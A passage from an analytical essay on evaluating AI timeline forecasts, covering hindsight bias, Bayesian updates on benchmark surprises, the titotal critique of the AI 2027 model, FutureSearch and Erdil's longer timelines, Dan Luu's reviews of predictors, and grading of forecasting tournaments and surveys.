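| Recognizing images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The reconstruction should include all four results, even though people mainly remember the first two. AI did worse than forecast on the last one. The MATH result was still very surprising, since Lifland had given a score that high less than a 5% chance.

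The result's bearing on transformative AI is less clear. Lifland admitted underrating how fast AI tends to improve on new language benchmarks, citing SuperGLUE, where AI passed human performance in about a year and a half. That explains the bad forecast, but it also weakens the result as evidence. If scores on new benchmarks usually rise quickly, they would probably have done so whether transformative AI was coming in 2036 or 2080. Lifland also mentioned an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, which had found weak signs that forecasters expected *more* progress than occurred.

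On the other hand, Lifland had doubted that models like GPT-3 could be scaled up into AGI, and a language model had just done something that would be very unlikely if he were right. Such a large miss is a reason to trust that doubt less on other questions too. A reviewer could defend multiplying the odds by anywhere from about 1.2 to 3, which would raise 10% to between 12% and 25%, a range that includes Lifland's 20%.

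In a reply to a comment, Lifland credited the update not only to the scores but also to Kokotajlo's work and second thoughts about earlier objections to shorter timelines. These arguments existed before July 2022, and Lifland gave no figure for how much each contributed. Lifland also called the method "very brittle" because it came down to an intuitive adjustment for how surprising the scores were. So although the size of the update was defensible, that is weak evidence that Lifland had a reliable way of arriving at it.

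Lifland's median for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad moved from 2047 to 2033, a bigger shift than for transformative AI. That also makes sense, because evidence from a mathematics test should affect a mathematics forecast the most.

The benchmark results belong in Cotra's dossier. Lifland's cutoff comes a few weeks before Cotra's, so Lifland's dossier has to exclude her post of August 3, even though Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's list of past forecasts, thinks it may have contributed to the later move to 2038. The next year's scores have to stay out too. In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had commissioned the contest, made new forecasts for June 2023. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH score came in at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th. These scores could support the argument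 that the surprise of 2022 was a one-off, or that people were right to learn from it, but they were not available to Lifland at the time.

### Benjamin Todd between two trends

Several of Todd's forecasts from early 2025 turned out too low, partly because Todd had often chosen values about halfway between the old trend and the faster trend since 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 (90% range 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterward (90% range 13 to 18).

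These figures use models released up to December 2025, so they can't go into Todd's dossier. By mid-March 2025, only about five new record-setting models had appeared since the break, and much of the gain had come with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. This could have been a single jump, after which progress would return to its old pace. When Epoch AI looked again in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), it found both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

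The later slopes can still illustrate the choice Todd faced. From March 2025 to the end of 2026 is about 1.75 years, in which the index would rise by 14.5 points on the slow trend and 27.1 on the fast one. Suppose each was equally likely to hold:

| Forecast | Miss if slow | Miss if fast | Expected squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend, 14.5 points | 0 | 12.6 | 79 |
| Midpoint, 20.8 points | 6.3 | 6.3 | 40 |
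| Fast trend, 27.1 points | 12.6 | 0 | 79 |

The midpoint is certain to miss, but it halves the expected squared error. If the fast trend has probability *p*, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is *p* × fast + (1 − *p*) × slow. A forecaster who gave the fast trend a probability of 30% to 70% should have forecast between 10.5 and 13.3 points a year, and the midpoint is 11.9.

This defense depends on squaring the errors. With absolute errors, all three forecasts have the same expected error of 6.3 points, so the midpoint is no better than the others. A better forecast would have been a distribution with two peaks, one for each trend. Todd also admits underweighting the chance that progress would speed up further. If there had been a 20% chance of 22 points a year, with the rest split evenly between the two trends, the best single forecast would have been 13.9 points a year instead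 of 11.9.

A fair account of the evidence available in March 2025 includes strong support for both short and long timelines. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved 25% of FrontierMath, when earlier models could solve almost none of it. Skeptics commenting on Todd's original article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, pointed to surveys in which AI researchers and superforecasters expected AGI much later. They also cited a test in which none of the leading models scored above 5% on the USA Math Olympiad. Students sat that exam on March 19 and 20, 2025, so a reviewer would have to check whether the models' results were published before or after Todd's article.

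Later news could mislead a reviewer in either direction. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reported a move away from very short timelines. Someone reviewing Todd that month might have complained that the forecasts were too fast.

Todd's other mistake, about how benchmark scores grow, cannot be excused in the same way. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer, rather than the percentage, grow at a steady rate. If a model starts at 2% and the odds double every period, it reaches about 4% after one period and 40% after five. Someone who saw the rise from 2% to 4% and expected two more points each period would forecast 12%. Knowing which trend would hold would not have prevented this error, because the forecaster would still have converted the right trend into the wrong score.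 A useful way to separate the two kinds of error is to check whether the mistake disappears once the forecaster has the missing fact.

### Judging a decision not to update

In March 2025 the research group METR published a paper on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length had been doubling about every seven months. A blogger argued in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* that trends of this kind do not justify expecting AGI before 2030.

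People with short timelines expected steady doubling, so the trend counts in their favor. But the tasks were mostly in software, and the trend could have continued for years without producing AI that can do most other jobs. A reviewer might multiply the odds of AGI before 2030 by a factor between 1 and 2.5. Someone who had given it a 10% chance could then reasonably arrive at anything from 10% to 22%, so leaving the estimate unchanged was defensible.

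The post now includes a 2026 edit that reads, "It looks like I was wrong!" The edit is honest and useful to anyone forecasting today, but neither it nor the AI news that prompted it belongs in the dossier, because neither was available at the time of the original judgment.

A person can also discount benchmark results on principle. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI notes that someone like him could expect the same scores as Lifland and still expect AGI much later, because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it. For such a person, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so ignoring it is consistent with their views.

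A skeptic who ignores high scores would have to ignore low scores as well. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites the weak performance of leading models on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, sets of puzzles that are easy for people. That is a legitimate argument, but anyone who makes it has to update if the scores rise. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and thinks AI has a 50% chance of failing the puzzles this year if AGI is that near and an 80% chance if it isn't. A failure should lower the 20% to 13.5%, and a pass should raise it to 38.5%. A skeptic who lowers the estimate after a failure but leaves it unchanged after a pass violates the rules of probability, and a reviewer can spot this error without knowing when AGI will arrive.

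### Keeping later knowledge out

The person who assembles the evidence already knows what happened. Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome they knew, even when told to, and reviewers of AI forecasts are not obviously better at it. One remedy is for one person to collect the evidence, remove names and later dates, and pass it to a second person, who estimates the likelihoods without knowing who made the forecast or what happened next.

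This works best for narrow questions. A retired statistician who has never heard of MATH could look at the scores up to August 2021 and say how surprising a score of 50% would be a year later. But any reader will know whether AI has made much progress since 2021, and one who knows enough to assess Cotra's argument about automating AI research probably also knows her name.

Hindsight can also bias the collector's choice of evidence. A dossier on 2022 compiled in 2026 will tend to focus on language models, because they turned out to matter. It helps to set a rule in advance, such as including every benchmark in a given contest or every objection in the comments under a post.

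A language model whose training data ended in mid-2022 might also stand in for a reader of that time, since the data includes nothing about GPT-4. A reviewer could give the model the dossier and ask how likely each result was under each hypothesis. Prompting a current model to answer as if it were 2022 is much less promising, because Fischhoff's students failed at a similar task.

Later information can still leak into a model with an early cutoff. Web pages can keep their original dates after people rewrite them, as the 80,000 Hours article and the blogger's 2026 edit show, so text labeled 2022 may contain facts from 2024. Developers may also have trained the model further on data from after the cutoff. Finally, a detailed question about a benchmark can suggest that something notable happened on it, because people rarely ask such questions otherwise.

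A reviewer can test for leaks by asking the model about pairs of later events that looked equally likely beforehand, only one of which happened. If it consistently rates the events that happened as more likely, later information has leaked into it. A model that passes this test may still give poor estimates, because a model from 2022 is much weaker at reasoning than today's models and may repeat whatever opinion was most common in its training data.

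Statistical trends are easier to limit to the data available by a given date. In its 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores up to a cutoff, checked each against later scores, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested testing her model similarly, by building it from 2018 information alone and seeing whether it predicted 2020.

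Hindsight can affect the choice of curves even when the data are clean. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Hardly anyone would have thought to draw separate lines before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

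## Examining the reasoning behind a forecast

Once reviewers know what evidence the forecaster had, they can check how the forecaster got from it to a date. Five questions help, and none of them depends on what happened later:

- Did the forecaster state the assumptions that matter most?
- Does the date survive reasonable changes to those assumptions?
- If someone runs the model backward, does it fit the past?
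- Did the forecaster answer the best counterarguments?
- Would different evidence have led to a different date?

Failing the last test does the most damage, because a method that gives the same date on any evidence isn't using the evidence.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The group answered briefly at the time and at length that December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Their exchange touches on all five questions.

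### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the group's two models extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes 80% of the time. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set the required horizon at a month and a half of work, and Lifland set it at ten years.

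If growth is exponential, every doubling of the horizon takes equally long. The model gave a weight of about 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which never exceeds 45. On this curve, the horizon therefore becomes infinite by about the end of 2028, wherever it started and whatever threshold the forecaster chose.

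To show how odd this is, titotal considered a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The table gives the time needed to reach Lifland's threshold, taken as 20,000 working hours:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
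| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, starting with AI 60 billion times less capable delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. The full model was less extreme because it gave more than half its weight to other curves. When a Reddit user ran the full model with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

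The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because on their theory doublings get faster as AI gets more capable. If we extend the same curve back to 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the whole progression about 160. This is a good answer to the thought experiment, but it doesn't justify choosing 4.5 months and 10% for the AI of 2025, and those two numbers alone determine when the horizon becomes infinite. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, that would happen after 90 months rather than 45. The original model used a fixed 10%, which Lifland replaced with a range in his May 2025 revision.

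### The arguments for the curve

The group mainly argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. titotal found infinite horizons implausible, since people could accomplish an enormous amount even in a thousand years. The group answered that the horizon is relative to people, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to be able to do whatever people can.

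The group is right about the definition, but the argument shows only that growth must speed up eventually, and the model had it speeding up from a 15-minute horizon. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial once tasks take weeks or months. Lifland also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without first checking what the estimates implied, and by those estimates the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. The group kept the curve for their next model because they found nothing better that was equally simple, but they made each doubling 8% easier instead of 10%. They now think superexponential growth deserved more than the 45% they originally gave it.

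The 11 past data points were too few to settle the matter. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached infinity and the other only a few months. The group agreed that many different curves fit the data.

They also dropped one argument after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, which the group had counted as a reason to expect accelerating growth. But shorter delays bring release dates closer together, so a trend based on those dates makes recent progress look faster than it was.

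### Running the model backward

The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. It estimated that research in early 2025 was going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, and that a superhuman coder would raise this to 8.5 times. When titotal ran the calculation backward to 2022, it gave about 0.6, which would mean AI had slowed research down.

The cause was a programming error. For the point halfway to a superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add back the 1, which gives 1.87. The error made AI research speed up too early, and correcting it pushed the model's median date later by nine months.

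With the error fixed, the superexponential curve fit past time horizons much better, while the exponential one fit the earliest results worse. The group says the good fit was partly luck, since they had not run this test before publishing. They could have run it in April 2025 with the data they already had.

The second model's write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and used it to forecast when AI would match the best human score of about 1.5. But the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, partly with the curve in mind, instead of the curve's output. The group pointed out that the write-up did include those dates, and titotal withdrew a claim that it had left them out. The group agreed that the explanation was unclear, and later removed the RE-Bench stage.

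The write-up also reported that changing the curve's upper limit made little difference. The group tried limits from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the target of 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target. The group had grounds for a high limit, including the scores people had already achieved, but their test could not show how much the forecast depended on the limit being high.

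### The published graph

The *AI 2027* website showed a curve rising through past results to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland had planned to plot one of the model's trajectories but ran out of time, so the curve did not come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon was 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. The group later discovered that a bug had applied the 15% to doublings of the *logarithm* of the time horizon, so the curve didn't match its caption either.

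After OpenAI released new models in April 2025, Alexander and Kokotajlo cited the models' results on this graph as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". The group argues in its defense that the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the forecasting model's central trajectory, so comparing the new results with the model's actual output would have made them look like even stronger evidence for short timelines. They are probably right about the direction, but a result that matches a hand-made curve doesn't test the forecasting model, and few people looking at the graph could have known that the curve wasn't the model's output.

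### What the critique changed

The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. Fixing everything the two had raised, along with a few problems the group found itself, made the simpler model's median with Lifland's inputs 27 months later, moving it from August 2027 to November 2029. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Only nine of the 27 months came directly from correcting an error titotal found.

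In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group still rejects the claims that the model was "bad" and that it had too many parts for so little data. They also reject titotal's view that people shouldn't base life decisions on such models, arguing that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI, and that a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This argument is reasonable, but a rough model can also make an intuition look more precise than it is. The group has since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

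The more a person relied on the model, the more its errors count against their forecast. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 before the model existed, based on arguments about training AI agents and on a much cruder calculation. Working on the model helped move his median later, to 2028. The errors therefore weaken the model's support for 2027 more than they weaken his original reasons.

These judgments don't depend on when AGI arrives. Using code implying that AI slowed research down in 2022 was a mistake even if a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, and the group was right that a human-relative time horizon can be infinite even if no such coder appears before 2040.

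### FutureSearch's case for 2033

The forecasters at FutureSearch used the group's second model and got a much later date. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, explains that they roughly agreed on when AI would master RE-Bench, but expected the remaining steps to a superhuman coder to take about three times as long:

| Remaining step | FutureSearch | *AI 2027* group |
|---|---|---|
| Handling very large codebases | 11 months | 3 months |
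| Working without clear feedback | 18.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 13.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Other gaps, such as coordination among agents | 14.7 months | 4.3 months |
| Total | 57.5 months | 18.3 months |

This argument for a long timeline is unusually good because a critic can dispute each number separately. For example, the *AI 2027* group started from an estimate that the price of AI output was falling about 50-fold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold, and anyone can check both figures against prices a year later.

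The largest disagreement was about feedback. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, developers are unlikely to need much less than six months to build an AI that can do it, because people would need that long to produce training examples or check the results. This assumes that AI has to practice on tasks of roughly the length it will perform. If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, most of the 14-month difference disappears. Schwarz says that FutureSearch disagreed about how much these skills would carry over, but offers little evidence either way.

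FutureSearch then moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033 to account for possibilities outside the model. Governments might intervene, a geopolitical crisis might break out, and AI companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their top priority. Schwarz calls the shift about a year, though it is 22 months, and doesn't say how much of it comes from each possibility. Lifland and Jurkovic describe the joint forecast as assuming no government slowdown, so it is unclear whether FutureSearch's 2033 date and their own dates are answers to the same question. A reviewer could accept the four steps and still find this last adjustment poorly supported.

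### Ege Erdil's case against benchmarks

In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil debated AI timelines with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes the main dispute as whether agency, roughly the ability to pursue goals independently, is much harder to build than specialized skill. Erdil thought it was, and expected AI to take at least another 30 to 35 years to transform the economy, compared with Barnett's 10 to 15. The person who posted the summary had not listened to the recording, so these figures may not be exact.

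If Erdil is right about agency, AI can keep passing exams without getting much closer to replacing the people who pass them. This is a good reason to discount benchmarks, but to arrive at a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast AI is gaining the missing abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts much of the same premise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and cannot automate all office work, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030.

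In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil argued that AGI would take about another 30 years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's 30-year and 2040 forecasts are for different milestones, so we can't measure how much his view changed by subtracting one date from the other. But giving a 20% chance to such a drastic outcome within about two years shows that he doesn't rule out short timelines on principle.

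Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that fit the theory, because they concern tasks instead of exam scores. By then he expects AI to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If AI fails at these, progress is slower than even Erdil thought, but we would learn less from success, since he expects it. A better test of his long timeline would be a list of tasks that he expects AI to still be unable to do in 2030.

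### How Dan Luu checks reasons

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (September 2026), Luu examines Zitron's arguments as well as his results. Luu notes that a person could have Zitron's record despite sensible reasoning, or could be right every time for bad reasons.

Several of the faults Luu finds in Zitron's predictions were visible when he made them. In 2024, Zitron argued that AI would stay at its current level because its tendency to make things up would never improve further. Luu pointed out that same year that AI could already write passable code if someone ran it in a loop until the code compiled and passed its tests. So Zitron's conclusion did not follow, even if individual answers stopped improving.

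Zitron also contradicted himself about Google. In one place he argued that the company was so desperate for growth that it would push AI into everything. In another, he called its target of 500 million users for the Gemini assistant so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job. A company willing to put AI everywhere can reach almost any number of users. Gemini later reached 750 million, but a reader could have spotted the contradiction before then.

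People could dispute how Luu chose the claims. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to, and dropped claims that were unfalsifiable or true almost by definition. Someone else might get a different list from ChatGPT, and a list drawn from well-known posts may overrepresent the boldest claims. Luu also graded the claims alone, and corrected the review after a reader pointed out that a prediction scored as being about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

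The hardest case is Zitron's prediction about OpenAI. A Reddit user had counted it as a failed prediction of collapse, but Luu found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. OpenAI raised the money, so Zitron was right. Luu left the claim out because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other. Zitron's defenders could object that leaving it out removes a correct prediction from his record.

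Luu's rule of leaving out trivial claims is still sensible, provided the reviewer also applies it to short-timeline forecasters. Suppose someone makes ten bold predictions at 99% confidence and all ten fail, for an average Brier score of 0.98. If they add 90 near-certainties at 99% and all of those come true, the average drops to 0.10, which looks excellent.

Luu's treatment of Zitron's confidence is easier to challenge. Luu reads some of Zitron's insults as probabilities of at least 99.9999%. But Zitron never gave such a number, and someone who writes that an executive deserves to be fired may just be angry. It is fair to call Zitron overconfident, but his language is too vague for a precise score.

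### What the futurists got wrong

Luu had used the same approach in 2022 on well-known futurists, taking the names from Wikipedia to avoid picking favorites. All of them had poor records. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the predictions behind that figure and got 7%.

Kurzweil's reasoning about lifespans was weak enough that a reader in 2001 could have rejected it. He wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. It was actually rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the gains had been roughly steady or slowing since 1950. Kurzweil had rounded the number up and assumed an acceleration that the data did not show. The superexponential curve in the *AI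 2027* model also reaches infinity by assuming acceleration, but an accelerating curve at least fit the data in that case, although the data weren't enough to determine which such curve was right.

For comparison, Luu chose from memory people whose predictions had turned out well, including the programmer Steve Yegge, at 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, at 100%. Luu concludes that good predictors know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while bad ones apply one big idea to everything. This may be true, but as Luu acknowledges, choosing people because they succeeded and then looking for what they have in common is a weak way to show it. Philip Tetlock's research on forecasters provides some independent support. Luu read it only after writing nearly all of the review, and largely agreed with it.

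The percentages also aren't directly comparable. Caplan scored 100% mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. That takes judgment, but less than predicting a new technology ten years ahead.

### Right for the wrong reason

A forecast can come true without testing the argument behind it. Suppose the first superhuman coder arrives in 2033 because a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of AI chips for several years. FutureSearch would have the right date and could fairly take credit for mentioning such a war, but its estimate of 18.3 months for learning to work without feedback would be no better supported than before. Before crediting an argument, a reviewer should check whether the events it predicted along the way happened, such as slow progress on tasks without clear feedback.

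A sound argument can also lead to a bad forecast. In spring 2025, someone could reasonably have extended METR's seven-month doubling time, since there were few data points and the recent speedup might have been temporary. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, the *AI 2027* group estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. Someone who had assumed seven months should now revise that figure, even though their original reasoning was sound.

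### When caution stops responding to evidence

Nearly every careful forecaster allows for unknown obstacles, as Lifland did in April 2025 by choosing a later median than either model's. The group later remarked that expecting such delays had been "right thus far", but that remark is about the outcome. A better reason for the allowance is that a model with a few steps will usually omit some difficulties, which anyone could have known in advance.

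Sound caution can be expressed as a probability, which should fall when the expected trouble fails to appear. Cotra's 20% doubt that the methods of 2020 would ever work, for instance, should have fallen to between 11% and 17% after two years without a visible failure. Someone who keeps the same figure after that long, without a new reason, is wrongly treating the absence of trouble as uninformative. FutureSearch updated appropriately in 2026, when it brought its forecast forward by a year while still expecting the same kinds of obstacles.

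A forecast date can keep moving later even if the reasoning behind it is sound. If AGI needs a breakthrough that has a 5% chance of happening each year, the median date is always between 13 and 14 years away, even after ten years without the breakthrough. But under that assumption, the date should move by only one year per year. Kurzweil's date for unlimited life expectancy moved from 2011, in a forecast made in 2001, to 2029, in one made in 2016. That is a delay of 18 years in 15 years, so he needed some further explanation.

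Skeptics can make their caution testable by saying what would overturn it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the view that AI will affect society much as earlier technologies did, "unless and until" there is a break such as AI recursively improving itself. This condition makes the view much easier to test than a general warning that progress is always slower than people think. It would be easier still to test if Narayanan specified how much AI must speed up its own development to count as a break.

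## Grading predictions that have already come due

Many people who forecast AGI also make forecasts that come due within a year or two, such as forecasts of benchmark scores or company revenues. A reviewer can grade these now without deciding what counts as AGI. But doing well on them is only weak evidence of a good AGI timeline, and the grades depend on choices that are easy to get wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

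From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on particular risks such as AI or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could not change their forecasts after October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

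By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. For four results in AI, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

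Neither group thought any of these results likely, but the experts were less surprised every time. Steinhardt's benchmark contest showed a similar pattern. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

Over all 38 questions, however, the experts had no advantage. Even in their own fields, they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. In climate technology, for example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate in the first and less accurate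 in the second. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect a lot from new technology rather than from knowing more about AI.

Individual participants of both types also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but still did not beat the trend rule. Reviewers of AI forecasts should make the same comparison, because predicting a score that anyone could have got by extending a line shows good sense but no special insight into AI.

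### Four surprises or one

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. A judge who started at even odds between the two groups would then be more than 98% confident in the experts' figures.

This treats the four results as unrelated. If they were, the experts' forecasts would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' a 1 in 32,000 chance. Hardly anyone in the tournament can have believed the odds were that low, because a person who heard that AI had far exceeded expectations on MATH would have expected it to do better on MMLU too.

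The opposite assumption is that one surprise, such as language models improving faster than expected, produced all four results. The four then count as one result, and the ratio is the same as for a single question, between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The judge ends up 68% to 79% confident in the experts.

The truth is probably between the two, but much closer to the second. Suppose AI could have gone through either a fast period, in which each of the four results had an 80% chance, or a slow one, in which each had a 5% chance. The experts gave the four results an average probability of 24.6%, which implies a 26% chance of a fast period. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% implies a 6% chance. Together, the four results favor the experts by only about 4 to 1, even though each result still depends partly on luck. After the first two or three results, both groups would be almost sure that the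 period is fast, so the next result would barely change the comparison between them.

Someone could argue that the Olympiad result was a second surprise, because it required the reasoning models that first appeared in 2024. Multiplying its ratio by the ratio for one of the other three gives between 8 and 13 to 1, and I see no good case for a much higher ratio.

The lower figure, 3 to 1, is also the safer mistake, because a judge who gives the evidence too little weight can correct that as more questions come due, many of them in 2030. If the evidence was really one surprise, using 65 to 1 will leave the judge nearly certain whom to trust, and it will take a great deal of contrary evidence to undo the error.

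### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The tournament's organizers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold distinctive views about the distant future. So far they don't seem to, since the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This means that neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't can claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

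The test was not very sensitive. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and some view was 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions reflected skill and the rest was luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. Views on risk also differ from views on timelines, since a person can expect AGI by 2030 and think it will be safe.

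### The 2025 survey

The website AI Digest ran a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
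| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, partly by coincidence. OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterward. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3 had already passed the earlier group's median before 2025 began. A reviewer should grade the two groups separately because they had different evidence.

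An outdated starting figure explains roughly two fifths of the revenue miss. The survey's starting figure included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the miss came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

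Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the revenue ranges, 58% contained the answer, compared with 87% of those for SWE-Bench Verified. The revenue result is weak evidence of overconfidence, because all 111 ranges were for the same number. If revenue had only tripled, many more of them would have contained it, and the same people would have looked well calibrated.

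The most useful comparison for judging timelines is between respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. The later group scored slightly better on the benchmarks, averaging 0.059 against −0.014 on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would still appear 39% of the time. People with shorter timelines made higher forecasts, which would have helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-Bench Verified.

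Hardly any skeptics took part, so the result doesn't vindicate them. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so "longer timelines" here mostly means the 2030s. The result does suggest that a year of benchmark scores isn't enough to distinguish someone who expects AGI in 2029 from someone who expects it in 2036.

Forecasters have not always made the same mistakes. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 69 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament and found no overall bias, but only because forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. A reviewer who looks only at the total can miss large errors that cancel out. Some of the questions also had little to do with AI, such as one that used a measure based on supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

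### The expert panel's misses

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Several of LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date long before then.

By the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath reached 40%, above even Todd's relatively optimistic forecast of 32%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July.

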